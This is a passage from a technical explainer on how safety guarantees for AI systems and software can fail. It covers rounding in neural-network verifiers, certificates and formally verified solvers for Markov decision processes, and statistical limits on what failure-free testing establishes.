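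He then altered the weights so that rounding errors grew about a millionfold, while the exact-arithmetic guarantees stayed almost the same. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the program still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. The search now refuted 24 of these guarantees at the normal distance. It also refuted 204 guarantees for a clothing classifier (2.5 per cent of its certified images) and 370 for a photograph classifier (7.9 per cent).

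### What the proposed fixes cost

Jia and Rinard reject the remedy of verifying a slightly larger distance than the one claimed (for example, 0.1 for a claim about 0.09999) because the extra distance is not guaranteed to cover the rounding error, especially if an attacker can scale the network's scores. An exact solver would remove the verifier's own errors, but it would probably be much slower, and the network would still round when it ran. Restricting weights and intermediate values to a coarse grid eliminates the discrepancy because every implementation then gives the same result, but researchers know less about training and verifying such networks.

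Murray instead computes an upper bound on the effect of rounding for every input within distance ε. The winning score must lead by L × ε plus this bound. His method gave no guarantee in any case where the searches had found a false guarantee. The table shows the percentage of test inputs that the method certified for networks running in 32-bit arithmetic. In the last column, the method tightens the rounding bound using measurements from a 64-bit run of the same network.

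| Dataset | Ignoring rounding | With rounding bound | With tightened bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST-ByClass (characters) | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST-Balanced (characters) | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

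The loss on CIFAR-10 is large mainly because a photograph's pixel values are large compared with the change the guarantee has to cover. The size of the network is not the cause, since the first of the two character classifiers has the same design and loses little. Each check takes a few milliseconds on a laptop, after a one-off computation of at most a few minutes per network. GPUPoly, an existing verifier that accounts for 32-bit rounding, certified almost nothing on four of the five image classifiers in its standard 32-bit mode.

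Murray's rounding bound can be applied in 64-bit arithmetic without losing any guarantees, but in 16-bit arithmetic the method certifies nothing. This is a serious limit for current AI systems, because specialised AI hardware favours 16-bit and even 8-bit formats. Some hardware multiplies 16-bit numbers but adds the products in 32 bits, and Murray suggests that modelling this could make guarantees possible on such hardware.

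Another approach is to verify the program code itself, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code for which the right answer was known, ranging from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict in 11 per cent of cases and a wrong one in 3 per cent, so about one verdict in five was wrong. In most of the other cases they reached no verdict.

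With any method, the guarantee covers only the arithmetic that the verifier assumed. Murray's theory, for example, assumes that the processor rounds each operation separately to the nearest number, and it does not yet cover fused operations. Jia and Rinard therefore recommend that verifiers state which implementations their results apply to. The operator then has to run the network on one of those implementations. Software that fixes the order of operations can help, but according to *TAO* it reduces performance considerably and takes considerable engineering work.

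## Certificates and machine-checked software

Interval iteration with directed rounding gives valid bounds only if the program implementing it has no bugs. Probabilistic model checkers are large programs, and on the 80 problems in the revised practitioner's guide, mcsta gave wrong answers even with methods whose soundness had been proved on paper. Schäffeler (2025), in *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes*, compares two remedies. A program can produce a certificate with each result for a smaller, independent program to check, or programmers can prove once that the program is correct for every input.

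Both remedies use a proof assistant, a program that lets people write definitions and proofs and checks every step. The projects described here use Isabelle/HOL. A small core of Isabelle does the checking, so a bug in the much larger tools that help people find proofs cannot make it accept a false theorem.

### An upper bound that anyone can check

Some results are easier to check than to find. Anyone can see whether a list of names is in alphabetical order without knowing how a program sorted it. A certifying algorithm outputs extra data that makes harder results easy to check. Competitions for SAT solvers, programs that determine whether a logical formula can be true, already use verified checkers to check results with such data.

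To certify an upper bound on the maximal risk, Chatterjee and colleagues propose a list u with one number for each state. A separate program checks the list with the same test that optimistic value iteration uses on its own guesses. It applies the Bellman operator T once and accepts the list as an upper bound if no number rises, that is, if Tu ≤ u.

For the four-state agent, a certificate could list the bounds 0.11 for *fault*, 0.0014 for *work*, 0 for *done* and 1 for *failure*.

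| State | Claimed bound | After applying T |
|---|---|---|
| *fault* | 0.11 | 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.11 = 0.105 |
| *work* | 0.0014 | 0.012 × 0.11 = 0.00132, by *staged* |

Neither number rises, so the maximal risk from *work* is at most 0.0014. Suppose someone wants a certificate for the false claim that this risk is at most 0.001. The bound for *fault* must then be at most 0.001 / 0.012, or about 0.0833. But T turns 0.0833 into 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.0833, or about 0.0917, which is higher, so the checker rejects the certificate.

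Chatterjee and colleagues derive the rule from the Knaster–Tarski theorem, a general result about monotone functions. For lists of probabilities, the argument is short. Let D be the set of all lists u with Tu ≤ u, and let m be the greatest list that lies below every list in D. In each state, the value of m is the greatest lower bound of the values of the lists in D.

1. For every u in D, m ≤ u, so monotonicity gives Tm ≤ Tu ≤ u. Tm therefore lies below every list in D. Since m is the greatest list that does, Tm ≤ m.
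2. Applying T to both sides gives T(Tm) ≤ Tm, so Tm is itself in D, and therefore m ≤ Tm.

Together these give Tm = m, so m is a fixed point. Every other fixed point is also in D, so it cannot be smaller than m. The true risks are the smallest fixed point, so they equal m, and every u in D is an upper bound on them.

### Why the checker uses exact fractions

Consider again the one-state system that leaves *running* with probability δ = 10⁻⁶ per step and has a true risk of 0.5. If x is the claimed bound, one application of T gives

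Tx = (1 − δ)x + δ/2 = x + δ(½ − x)

For a false claim of 0.4, the result is 0.4000001. The value rises, so the claim fails the test, but only by 10⁻⁷. A checker with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, which some linear-programming solvers use, would accept the claim.

A checker that rounds can accept a false claim even with no tolerance. With δ = 10⁻¹⁶, the claim of 0.4 fails by only 10⁻¹⁷, which is less than the gap between neighbouring 64-bit floating-point numbers near 0.4. Floating-point arithmetic then returns 0.4, and the checker accepts the false claim. Rounding can also make a checker reject a true bound.

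Chatterjee and colleagues' checker therefore computes with exact fractions. For δ = 10⁻⁶, it compares 4,000,001/10,000,000 with 4,000,000/10,000,000 and rejects the claim. Exact fractions take much less computation here than in value iteration, because the checker applies T only once. Applying T thousands of times makes the numerators and denominators longer and longer.

### Lower bounds need proof of progress

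A safety claim needs only an upper bound, but refuting a claim, or showing how precise an upper bound is, requires a lower bound. To certify a list l as a lower bound, it is not enough to check that T does not lower it, so that l ≤ Tl. By the mirror image of the argument above, such a list lies below the greatest fixed point of T, but the true risks are the smallest fixed point. In the four-state agent, the list with 1 in every state is also a fixed point, because *done* leads only to itself, so the test would accept the claim that the agent is certain to fail.

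To prevent this, Chatterjee and colleagues add a ranking function, which gives each state a whole number or infinity. Failure states have rank 0. Every other state with a finite rank must have a possible next state whose rank is at least 1 lower, so some path from it reaches failure in at most as many steps as its rank. The checker allows a positive lower bound only for states with a finite rank. Since *done* leads only to itself, its rank must be infinite and its lower bound 0. The inequality l ≤ Tl then limits the lower bounds for *fault* and *work* to at most 0.1 and 0.0012, their true values.

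When a policy can choose to loop, a path to failure is not enough to justify a lower bound on the maximal risk. In the example of an agent passing a document between *draft* and *review*, the maximal risk is 0.5, and failure is possible only after publishing. A claimed lower bound of 0.9 in both states is therefore false, but T lowers neither value because passing the document back and forth preserves 0.9. Both states also have a path to failure through publishing, but that path cannot justify the claim because publishing carries a risk of only 0.5.

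The checker therefore counts only actions whose average next value is at least the claimed one. For the claim of 0.9, publishing doesn't count, so each state's rank would have to exceed the other's, which is impossible with finite ranks. For the correct claim of 0.5, publishing counts, so *review* can have rank 1 and *draft* rank 2.

Lower bounds on a minimal probability, such as the smallest chance under any policy that an agent finishes its task, need a stricter ranking function. In every non-target state with a finite rank, each available action must have a possible next state of lower rank, so that every policy has a positive probability of reaching the target from that state.

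For expected costs, even upper bounds need a ranking function. By the usual convention, a run that never reaches its goal has infinite cost. But the value 0 satisfies the Bellman equation at a state that loops forever at no cost per step, so the simple test would accept 0 as an upper bound on an infinite cost. The ranking function rules this out by proving that the goal is reachable from every state where the certificate gives a finite bound.

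### How often Storm could certify its results

Chatterjee and colleagues added certificates to Storm and tested them on 447 benchmark problems. Each attempt had 15 minutes and 16 GB of memory, and the upper and lower bounds had to agree to within one part in a million in every state. (The paper describes the set as 366 problems from a standard collection and 71 others, which makes only 437, but the results for each method add up to 447.)

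| Method | Valid certificate | Invalid certificate | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy iteration with exact fractions | 351 | 0 | 96 |
| Interval iteration, ordinary rounding | 171 | 225 | 51 |
| Interval iteration, directed rounding | 249 | 147 | 51 |
| Interval iteration, smoothing (γ = 0.9) | 340 | 35 | 72 |
| Interval iteration, directed rounding and smoothing (γ = 0.05) | 338 | 44 | 65 |

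More than half of the certificates from ordinary interval iteration failed the check. Their bounds may still be correct, but a user with an invalid certificate has no proof of that. A list of correct bounds can fail because it must pass the test in every state, and close to the true values there is almost no margin for rounding. In the one-state system, for example, T lowers the valid bound 0.5 + 10⁻¹¹ by only 10⁻¹⁷.

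Directed rounding helped, but 147 certificates still failed. One possible reason is that the program had already rounded the model's transition probabilities to the nearest floating-point numbers, while the checker used the exact probabilities.

Smoothing was more effective. It replaces each new value with a mixture of the old and new values, γu + (1 − γ)Tu. If this mixture is at most u, then subtracting γu from both sides and dividing by 1 − γ gives Tu ≤ u, so Chatterjee and colleagues can use u as an ordinary certificate. From some point on, smoothing makes the values change in every step, which leaves some margin for rounding errors, but it also slows convergence.

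Exact policy iteration and interval iteration with both directed rounding and smoothing each solved many problems that the other could not, and together they certified 396 of the 447. Exact policy iteration solved a larger share of these problems than of those in the revised guide, probably because the guide's set leaves out easy problems.

Exact policy iteration usually took less than twice as long when it also produced a certificate. The combined version of interval iteration typically took 1.5 to 4 times as long. Runs on models with up to 100,000 states usually took less than a minute, while runs on models with more than 10 million usually timed out.

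Storm checks its own certificates, but it can also export them with the model to a separate checker that Chatterjee and colleagues proved correct in Isabelle. Using this checker with exact policy iteration roughly doubled the total time, and some further problems exceeded the limits. The checker took a few seconds for models with about 100,000 states and usually less than 30 seconds for a million. Parsing the exported text files was a major bottleneck, so a more compact file format could make the checker considerably faster.

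During development, failed certificate checks exposed bugs in the new code. The certificates also provide the first formally certified reference results for the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, which developers use to test tools like Storm. A public archive, *Artifact* (2025), contains the checker, its Isabelle proofs and the modified version of Storm, so others can repeat the experiments.

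### Farkas certificates and exact solvers

An older type of certificate uses Farkas' lemma, which pairs each system of linear inequalities with a second system so that exactly one of the two has a solution. A solution to one system therefore proves that the other has none.

Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz (2024), in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, apply certificates to MDPs. To prove that some policy's risk is at least a given value, they list how often, on average, a run under that policy takes each action in each state. The checker confirms that runs do not leave any state more often than they enter it, counting the start as one entry, and then adds up the resulting probability of failure.

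For the one-state system, the certificate is a single number, 1,000,000, which is the expected number of steps taken from *running*. Each step leaves the state with probability 10⁻⁶, so the expected number of departures is one, matching the single start. Each step fails with probability 5 × 10⁻⁷, so the total risk is 0.5. A larger number would imply a higher risk, but the checker would reject it because it would also imply more than one departure. The policy alone would be less useful, because the checker would first have to compute the policy's failure probability.

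Farkas certificates can also cover several requirements at once, for example that a policy reaches its goal with probability at least 0.9 and encounters an error with probability at most 0.2. They help identify a small part of the model that is enough to establish the result, which is useful for finding out why a system fails. Their main weakness is handling loops. Chatterjee and colleagues report that earlier versions applied only to models without end components, or needed an additional certificate for the complete list of them. By contrast, a fixed-point certificate for a probability needs at most one ranking function.

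An exact solver provides a certificate without extra work, because the exact risks satisfy Tx = x and so pass the tests for both upper and lower bounds once the ranking function is added. However, exact arithmetic takes a lot of computation. Giro (2012), in *Efficient computation of exact solutions for quantitative model checking*, reduces this computation by starting from the answer of an ordinary model checker. He converts the policy that the model checker returns as best into a starting point for the simplex method, a standard linear programming algorithm that moves between candidate solutions until it finds the best one.

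If the policy produced by value iteration is optimal, the solver only has to confirm this in exact arithmetic. If not, the solver continues from that policy to the exact answer. In Giro's experiments, the faster variant of the simplex method took less time than value iteration had. The policy must have some chance of reaching the target from every state that can reach it; otherwise the method may report an error. Giro also gives a model for which value iteration cannot find the optimal policy with any stopping tolerance within the precision of 64-bit numbers.

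Schäffeler uses a similar combination for problems with a discount factor. A fast floating-point program computes an approximate answer, then a verified program that uses exact fractions checks the answer and iterates further if it is not accurate enough. On their own, the verified exact programs could handle models with up to hundreds of thousands of states. Updating values in place, which normally speeds up value iteration, made the fractions longer and the program slower.

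### Proving the program correct

The alternative is to verify the solver itself. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) do this for interval iteration on maximal and minimal probabilities in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*. They mention two errors that show why published proofs and ordinary testing may not be enough. The original pseudocode for sound value iteration contains a mistake that affects only 1 of the 78 models in the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, and mcsta's version of interval iteration for expected costs diverges on some inputs.

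Schäffeler found a gap in Martin Puterman's textbook proof that value iteration with in-place updates converges. The proof assumes, without giving a reason, that one policy can attain the maximum in all states at once. Such a policy exists, and Schäffeler supplied the missing construction.

Kohlen and colleagues started with a mathematical description of the algorithm and turned it into a fast program in several stages, proving at each stage that the guarantee still held. They first proved in Isabelle that the upper and lower lists enclose the true probabilities after any number of steps, and that the lists converge with exact arithmetic. They then replaced the real numbers with floating-point numbers and the abstract model with the data layout that mcsta uses. The result is code in LLVM's intermediate language, a low-level language that a compiler translates into processor instructions.

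The move to floating-point numbers required a separate proof for each operation, because an operation on lower bounds doesn't always produce a lower bound. For example, −2 is a lower bound for 1, but (−2) × (−2) = 4 is not a lower bound for 1 × 1. Kohlen and colleagues avoid this by excluding negative numbers. Taking the smaller of two values also needs a proof, because the smaller lower bound may belong to the larger value. If the true values are 5 and 6 and their lower bounds are 4 and 3, the program picks 3, the bound for 6. This is still safe, because 3 is also a lower bound for 5.

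The final theorem covers the LLVM code. If the input is a well-formed model, the program returns valid lower and upper bounds for every state. These bounds are valid whenever the program stops, so the proof does not depend on the stopping rule. The proof does not guarantee that the bounds will ever be close together. Rounding can stop them from getting closer, so the program also has a maximum number of iterations.

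Kohlen and colleagues tested convergence on 49 benchmark problems with 1 million to 100 million states, and in every case the bounds came within 10⁻⁶ of each other. The verified program was about as fast as two unverified versions in mcsta, one with ordinary rounding and one with hand-written directed rounding. Earlier verified software for MDPs used exact fractions and was far slower than unverified tools. The new program requires a processor with the AVX-512 instruction set.

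For very large models, the verified program is currently the more practical choice. The largest problems in this test had about ten times as many states as the models for which Storm usually ran out of time when producing certificates, although this test also used a computer with 128 GB of memory instead of 16. Certificates are more flexible. They cover expected costs as well as probabilities, and developers can change the solver without changing the checker or its proof, whereas changing the algorithm in a verified program means extending the proof.

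### What users still have to trust

Neither remedy covers the whole path from a real system to a reported risk.

| Part of the calculation | With a fixed-point certificate | With verified interval iteration |
|---|---|---|
| Transition probabilities and choice of failure states | Trusted | Trusted |
| Building the MDP from the model file | Trusted | Trusted |
| Merging end components | Checked through the result | Trusted |
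| Iteration and rounding | Checked through the result | Proved correct |
| Passing data to the verified program | Trusted | Trusted |
| Definitions used in the proof | Trusted | Trusted |
| Compiler and processor | Trusted | Trusted |

Engineers usually describe a model in a compact language, and the model checker expands this description into states and transitions. If the parser misreads a probability, the verified program returns valid bounds for the wrong model. Kohlen and colleagues point out that nobody would be warned. The same can happen with certificates, because the certificate checker receives the model that Storm has built. Chatterjee and colleagues have not verified the construction of the model, the export or the parsing of the exported files.

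The difference in merging end components matters because Hartmanns and colleagues suspect that bugs in mcsta's merging code caused some of its wrong answers. Fixed-point certificates are valid for models with end components, so the checker can test them against the original model, and a mistake in merging is likely to produce an invalid certificate. The verified interval iteration receives a model that mcsta has already simplified with unverified code. If that code changes the risk, the computed bounds are correct for the simplified model but may be wrong for the original. Verified code for finding end components already exists, and Kohlen and colleagues plan to verify the merging next.

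A machine-checked proof also depends on its definitions. While extending an earlier Isabelle library for MDPs, Kohlen and colleagues found a definition with two arguments in the wrong order. Isabelle had accepted it because a proof assistant checks whether a theorem follows from the definitions and cannot check whether a definition expresses what its author meant. Somebody therefore has to read the definitions and the final theorem, though this is much less work than reading the whole proof or program.

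Neither guarantee covers the accuracy of the model's numbers. If the four-state agent model's probability of entering *fault* is too low, a correct certificate can support a false safety claim. Detecting that error requires evidence about how the agent behaves.

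## Statistical evidence from test runs and learned transition probabilities

Evidence about how an agent behaves usually comes from running it. Testers can count how many runs end in failure, which requires no model, or they can record individual transitions to estimate the probabilities in a Markov chain or MDP. Either way, the result holds only at a stated confidence level, because an unsafe system can pass any finite series of tests by luck.

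### What a series of clean runs establishes

Suppose every run fails with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. All n runs then succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper confidence bound is the value of p that makes this probability 0.05:

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the rule of three is ln 20, rounded. At 95% confidence, it takes 2,995 runs without a failure to establish a limit of 1 in 1,000 on the failure probability, and 29,956 to establish a limit of 1 in 10,000. For the 1 in 10,000 limit, a test plan that allows one failure needs about 47,400 runs, and one that allows two needs about 63,000.

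*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that a 95 per cent confidence level means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of a test series without failures would be at most 5 per cent. It does not mean that the system has a 95 per cent probability of meeting the limit.

The four-state agent has a risk of 0.0012 if it chooses *staged* and 0.0007 if it chooses *direct*. Suppose a company tests many such agents against a limit of 1 in 1,000 and passes those that complete 2,995 runs without a failure. If 90 per cent of the agents choose *staged*, about two thirds of those that pass are over the limit, because an agent that chooses *staged* passes with probability 2.7 per cent and one that chooses *direct* with probability 12 per cent. The company also rejects 88 per cent of the agents that are within the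 limit. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, an agent needs a risk of about 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is about 1/28 of the limit.

### When the formula does not apply

Runs are often not independent. Salako and Zhao (2022) list several reasons in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. Inputs may arrive in sequences that stay for a while in a region where the software fails, and a failed run may corrupt the software's internal state, making the next failure more likely. Their model lets each outcome depend on the one before. Suppose that runs fail with probability 10⁻⁴ overall, but with probability 0.9 after a failure. Failures then come in bursts of ten on average, and a new burst starts only about once in 100,000 runs. The probability of seeing no failures in 29,956 runs is 74 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if runs were independent, so testers would need about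 ten times as many runs to bring it down to 5 per cent.

Test conditions must also match the conditions of use. Each kind of input has to appear in the tests as often as it will in operation, and testers have to notice every failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the reliability of the same operating system differs greatly from one site to another. In an MDP, the conditions include whoever makes the choices. If the testers' instructions always lead the agent to choose *direct*, runs without failures are no evidence that the system is safe when an attacker can make the agent choose *staged*.

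Finally, the system must stay the same. Developers usually repair software after a failure and start the count again. Although this discards all the earlier successes, it is less cautious than keeping the failure in the record and assuming that the repair changed nothing, according to an older result reported in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025). In one of the paper's examples, a program needs 4,602 successes if it never fails, but 9,229 tests in total if it fails once. If the failure comes at test 1,000, starting again requires 4,602 more tests, while keeping the record requires 8,229 more.

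### Why testing cannot establish one failure in a billion flights

Ordinary testing can establish a limit of 10⁻⁴ per run, but some safety requirements are far stricter. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a flight-control program whose probability of failure must be at most 10⁻⁹ in a 10-hour flight. They calculate that a program that just meets this requirement runs for 10¹⁰ hours on average before it fails. Waiting for one failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. The 95 per cent bound requires three times as many hours without a failure.

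Tests can sometimes run faster than real use. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 16 days. Faster testing doesn't help with flight control, where the program handles ten or more inputs per second and already uses most of the computer's capacity. Someone also has to check whether each output was correct, which may take longer than producing it.

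Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, which fit a trend to the failure rates seen as developers find and remove bugs. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of debugging. Even if this trend continued perfectly, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the flight-control requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

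Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a different route. They describe an observer's belief before testing by two numbers, a and b. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that the software survives another t hours is

((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

With a = 1, the observer gives the software an even chance of surviving another b + t₀ hours after t₀ failure-free hours of testing. Before the tests this figure was b, so each failure-free hour adds one hour to it. An observer who starts with no relevant knowledge (b = 0) and sees 1,000 failure-free hours gives the software an even chance of surviving another 1,000. For the figure to be a million hours after the same amount of testing, it must have been 999,000 hours before the tests.

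Littlewood and Strigini consider a required failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour sensible for critical aircraft systems. They cite a calculation that, even at this rate, there is about a 10 per cent chance that at least one aircraft in a fleet of 1,000 suffers the failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They advise designing the surrounding system so that no single program has to be this reliable. They also mention British nuclear guidelines under which nobody may assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software, where a demand is an occasion when the software has to act.

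### Adding evidence from before the tests

Littlewood and Strigini considered several sources of evidence that might supplement testing and found all of them too weak for a rate of 10⁻⁹. A development method that has succeeded in all of its n previous uses will succeed again with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), if one starts with no opinion about it. After ten successes that is 92 per cent, far from near-certainty. Letting several independently written programs vote has limited benefit, because some inputs are hard for all of them. Proofs apply to a formal description of the program and its environment, which may not match the real program and environment.

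For less extreme limits, prior evidence can save a lot of testing. Zhao and colleagues work with a single prior statement, such as "we are 90 per cent confident that the developers achieved their target rate". Many different starting beliefs are consistent with this statement, so they use the least favourable one, an approach known as conservative Bayesian inference. For clean tests, it places the 90 per cent exactly at the target and the other 10 per cent just above the limit, where an unacceptable system has the best chance of passing. Let θ be the prior confidence, g the target and λ the limit. After n clean miles, the odds that a self-driving car meets the limit are then at least about

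θ/(1 − θ) × e^(n(λ − g))

If the limit is the rate for human drivers in the United States, 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ fatal events per mile, and the target is 10⁻¹⁰, the formula gives the following distances for 95 per cent confidence (odds of 19 to 1).

| Prior confidence in the target | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 476 million |
| 50 per cent | 273 million |
| 90 per cent | 69 million |
| 95 per cent | 0 |

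The classical bound requires 275 million miles, a figure from a study by the RAND Corporation. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), an earlier version of the work by Zhao and colleagues, contrasts this with the 69 million. The lower figure is valid only if the 90 per cent is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the 90 per cent on simulation, on verification of simple safety subsystems that can stop the car, and on how often similar systems turned out to be safe. The required mileage depends heavily on this percentage, and the last row of the table shows that an assessor who starts at 95 per cent needs no road tests.

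A complete prior distribution can add unintended assumptions, even a uniform one, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Under a uniform prior, 4,602 failure-free demands are enough to conclude that the software will handle the next 46 correctly with probability 0.99. Salako and Muhammad kept only the probabilities that this prior assigns to three broad ranges of failure probability, then assumed the worst within each range. The same conclusion then required between 39,000 and 47,000 failure-free demands, depending on where they drew the boundaries. Assuming a uniform shape within the ranges, for which there was no evidence, had therefore reduced the number of tests required by about nine tenths.

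More failure-free tests can reduce an assessor's confidence. Salako and Zhao give an example in which an assessor is 75 per cent confident that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁵, but also suspects that the outcomes of successive runs may be linked. As failure-free runs accumulate, confidence that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁴ rises and then falls. An extremely long failure-free series starts to suggest that the tests were too easy or that the testers were missing failures. An isolated failure can then be reassuring, because it shows that the tests can reveal failures. If the software is simple enough that it might contain no faults, confidence no longer collapses, but it may level off below certainty. With 70 per cent prior confidence in perfection and 10 per cent in positively linked runs, it levels off at about 87.5 per cent.

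### Stopping when the result looks good

All the classical bounds above assume that testers choose the number of runs in advance. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) states this condition and calls choosing the sample size based on the data a well-known form of p-hacking (adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result).

Suppose an agent's true risk of failure per run is exactly 1 in 1,000, and testers want to show that it is lower. They plan 2,995 runs, enough to put the 95 per cent upper bound below 1 in 1,000 if there are no failures. If a failure occurs, they continue to 4,742 runs, enough to do the same with one failure. If a second failure occurs by then, they continue to 6,294, and so on. Each of these tests would be valid if chosen at the start, but using them in sequence gives the agent several chances to pass.

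| Runs | Failures allowed | Chance of having passed by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 0 | 5.0 per cent |
| 4,742 | 1 | 7.6 per cent |
| 6,294 | 2 | 9.4 per cent |
| 7,752 | 3 | 10.8 per cent |

Starting again after every failure is even worse if the repairs have no effect, because each new attempt has a 5 per cent chance of passing, so the agent is certain to pass eventually.

Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, prove that if someone keeps collecting data and recomputing a confidence interval of any common type, the interval will almost surely exclude the true value at some point. An analyst who can choose when to stop can therefore stop at that point.

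### Bounds that stay valid whenever testing stops

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each number of observations, that all contain the true value at once with a stated probability. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) notes that this is equivalent to the interval being valid at every stopping time, including those that depend on the data. Testers can therefore check the interval after every run and stop whenever they like.

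A betting game shows how to construct one. A bettor starts with 1 dollar and bets against the claim that the risk is q. Before each run, the bettor chooses a predicted risk u. A failure multiplies the bettor's money by u/q, and a clean run multiplies it by (1 − u)/(1 − q). If the claim is true, the average factor is

q × u/q + (1 − q) × (1 − u)/(1 − q) = 1

so the game is fair. By a theorem known as Ville's inequality, a bettor in a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. Testers can therefore reject q as soon as this happens. The values of q that they have not yet rejected form a 95 per cent confidence sequence.

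A bettor who always predicts a risk of 0 has (1 − q)⁻ⁿ dollars after n clean runs. For q = 0.001, the bettor reaches 20 dollars after 2,995 clean runs, the same number the ordinary zero-failure test requires. That test is therefore safe to stop at any time before the first failure. But the first failure leaves the bettor with nothing, so the testers cannot continue after it.

The bettor can keep some money after a failure by putting half on a risk of 0 and using the other half for predictions that adapt to the results. If those predictions start from a uniform prior, rejecting q = 0.001 takes about 3,690 runs without a failure, or about 16,000 runs if one fails. A plan that allows one failure from the start needs only 4,742 runs, so the freedom to stop at any time requires more testing. Predictions that concentrate on small risks would reduce the number of extra runs. The loss of precision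 is modest as the number of runs grows. According to *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018), the intervals can shrink almost as fast as ordinary ones, in proportion to 1/√n apart from logarithmic factors.

### Estimating transitions instead of whole runs

Statistical model checking estimates the probabilities in a formal model from sampled runs. For a Markov chain, the estimated failure probability is the fraction of runs that reach failure. Sampling also helps when the model is known but too large for value iteration. For an MDP, testers need the risk under the worst policy, but they might never try that policy. They can instead estimate the transition probabilities of every action and use them to compute the maximum risk over all policies.

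Estimating transition probabilities separately can also reduce the number of tests needed. Measuring the four-state agent's risk of 0.0012 to within 0.0002, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 115,000 whole runs under *staged*. About 15,000 trials of the *staged* action and 5,000 recoveries from *fault* give the same precision. This works only if testers can put the agent into *fault* on purpose, and if it then recovers as it would from a natural fault.

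In other models, small errors in the transition probabilities cause large errors in the risk, as rounding errors can in a very long random walk. If a walk starts in the middle of a line of only 100 steps and moves towards the bad end with probability 0.50 at each step, its risk of reaching that end before the good one is 0.50. The risk rises to 0.88 if the step probability is 0.51 and falls to 0.12 if it is 0.49.

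It takes about 9,600 observed steps to estimate the step probability to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence. An estimate of 0.50 from that many steps would only place the risk between 0.12 and 0.88. Near 0.50, an error in the step probability produces an error about 50 times as large in the risk. Estimating the risk to within 0.01 therefore requires knowing the step probability to within 0.0002, which takes about 24 million steps. Observing whole walks takes about as many steps for the same precision, because it requires about 9,600 walks that last 2,500 steps each on average.

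A model checker given only the estimate 0.50 would report a risk of 0.5. Interval iteration could compute this risk to ten digits, but the result would not reflect the uncertainty in the data.

### Carrying the uncertainty through the model

An interval MDP keeps this uncertainty by giving each transition probability a range instead of one value. The maximal risk is the largest over all policies and all probabilities within the ranges. Haddad and Monmege extend interval iteration to these models. They note that replacing an interval MDP with an ordinary one may require exponentially many actions, but that each step of value iteration can still be done in polynomial time.

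To find the highest average risk after an action, the algorithm first gives every possible next state its lowest allowed probability. It then distributes the remaining probability, starting with the riskiest state and raising each state's probability to its upper limit before moving to the next riskiest.

Suppose testers of the four-state agent have found these ranges:

| Transition | Lowest | Highest |
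|---|---|---|
| *work* to *failure*, by *direct* | 0.0005 | 0.0009 |
| *work* to *fault*, by *staged* | 0.010 | 0.014 |
| *fault* to *failure* | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| *fault* to *fault* | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| *fault* to *done* | 0.40 | 0.50 |

In *fault*, the lowest values add up to 0.89, which leaves 0.11 to distribute. Raising *failure* to its maximum of 0.06 uses 0.02 of this. The other 0.09 goes to staying in *fault*, which raises that probability to 0.54, and *done* stays at 0.40. The risk from *fault* is therefore at most 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.40), or about 0.130, and the risk from *work* is at most 0.014 × 0.130, or about 0.00183. With the most favourable probabilities instead, the maximal risk is about 0.00074. The limit of 0.001 lies between these two values, so the data are not enough to determine whether the agent meets it.

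Robust MDPs generalise this idea to sets of probabilities with other shapes. Grand-Clément explains that efficient algorithms usually assume rectangularity, meaning that the uncertain probabilities in one state can vary independently of those in the others. This assumption keeps the upper bound valid but can make it too high. For example, suppose a system fails only if an event happens in one state but not in the next, and the event has the same probability p in both. If p lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the risk p(1 − p) is at most 0.25. A rectangular model can use 0.6 in the first state and 0.4 in the second, which gives 0.6 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.36.

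### Confidence sequences for Markov decision processes

Most tools that learn an MDP sample transitions, compute confidence intervals for the probabilities, and solve the resulting interval MDP. They repeat these steps with more data until the bounds on the risk are close enough. Ordinary confidence intervals are not valid here because the data determine when sampling stops. Kueffner and colleagues report that most earlier work used them anyway and that its correctness proofs therefore fail.

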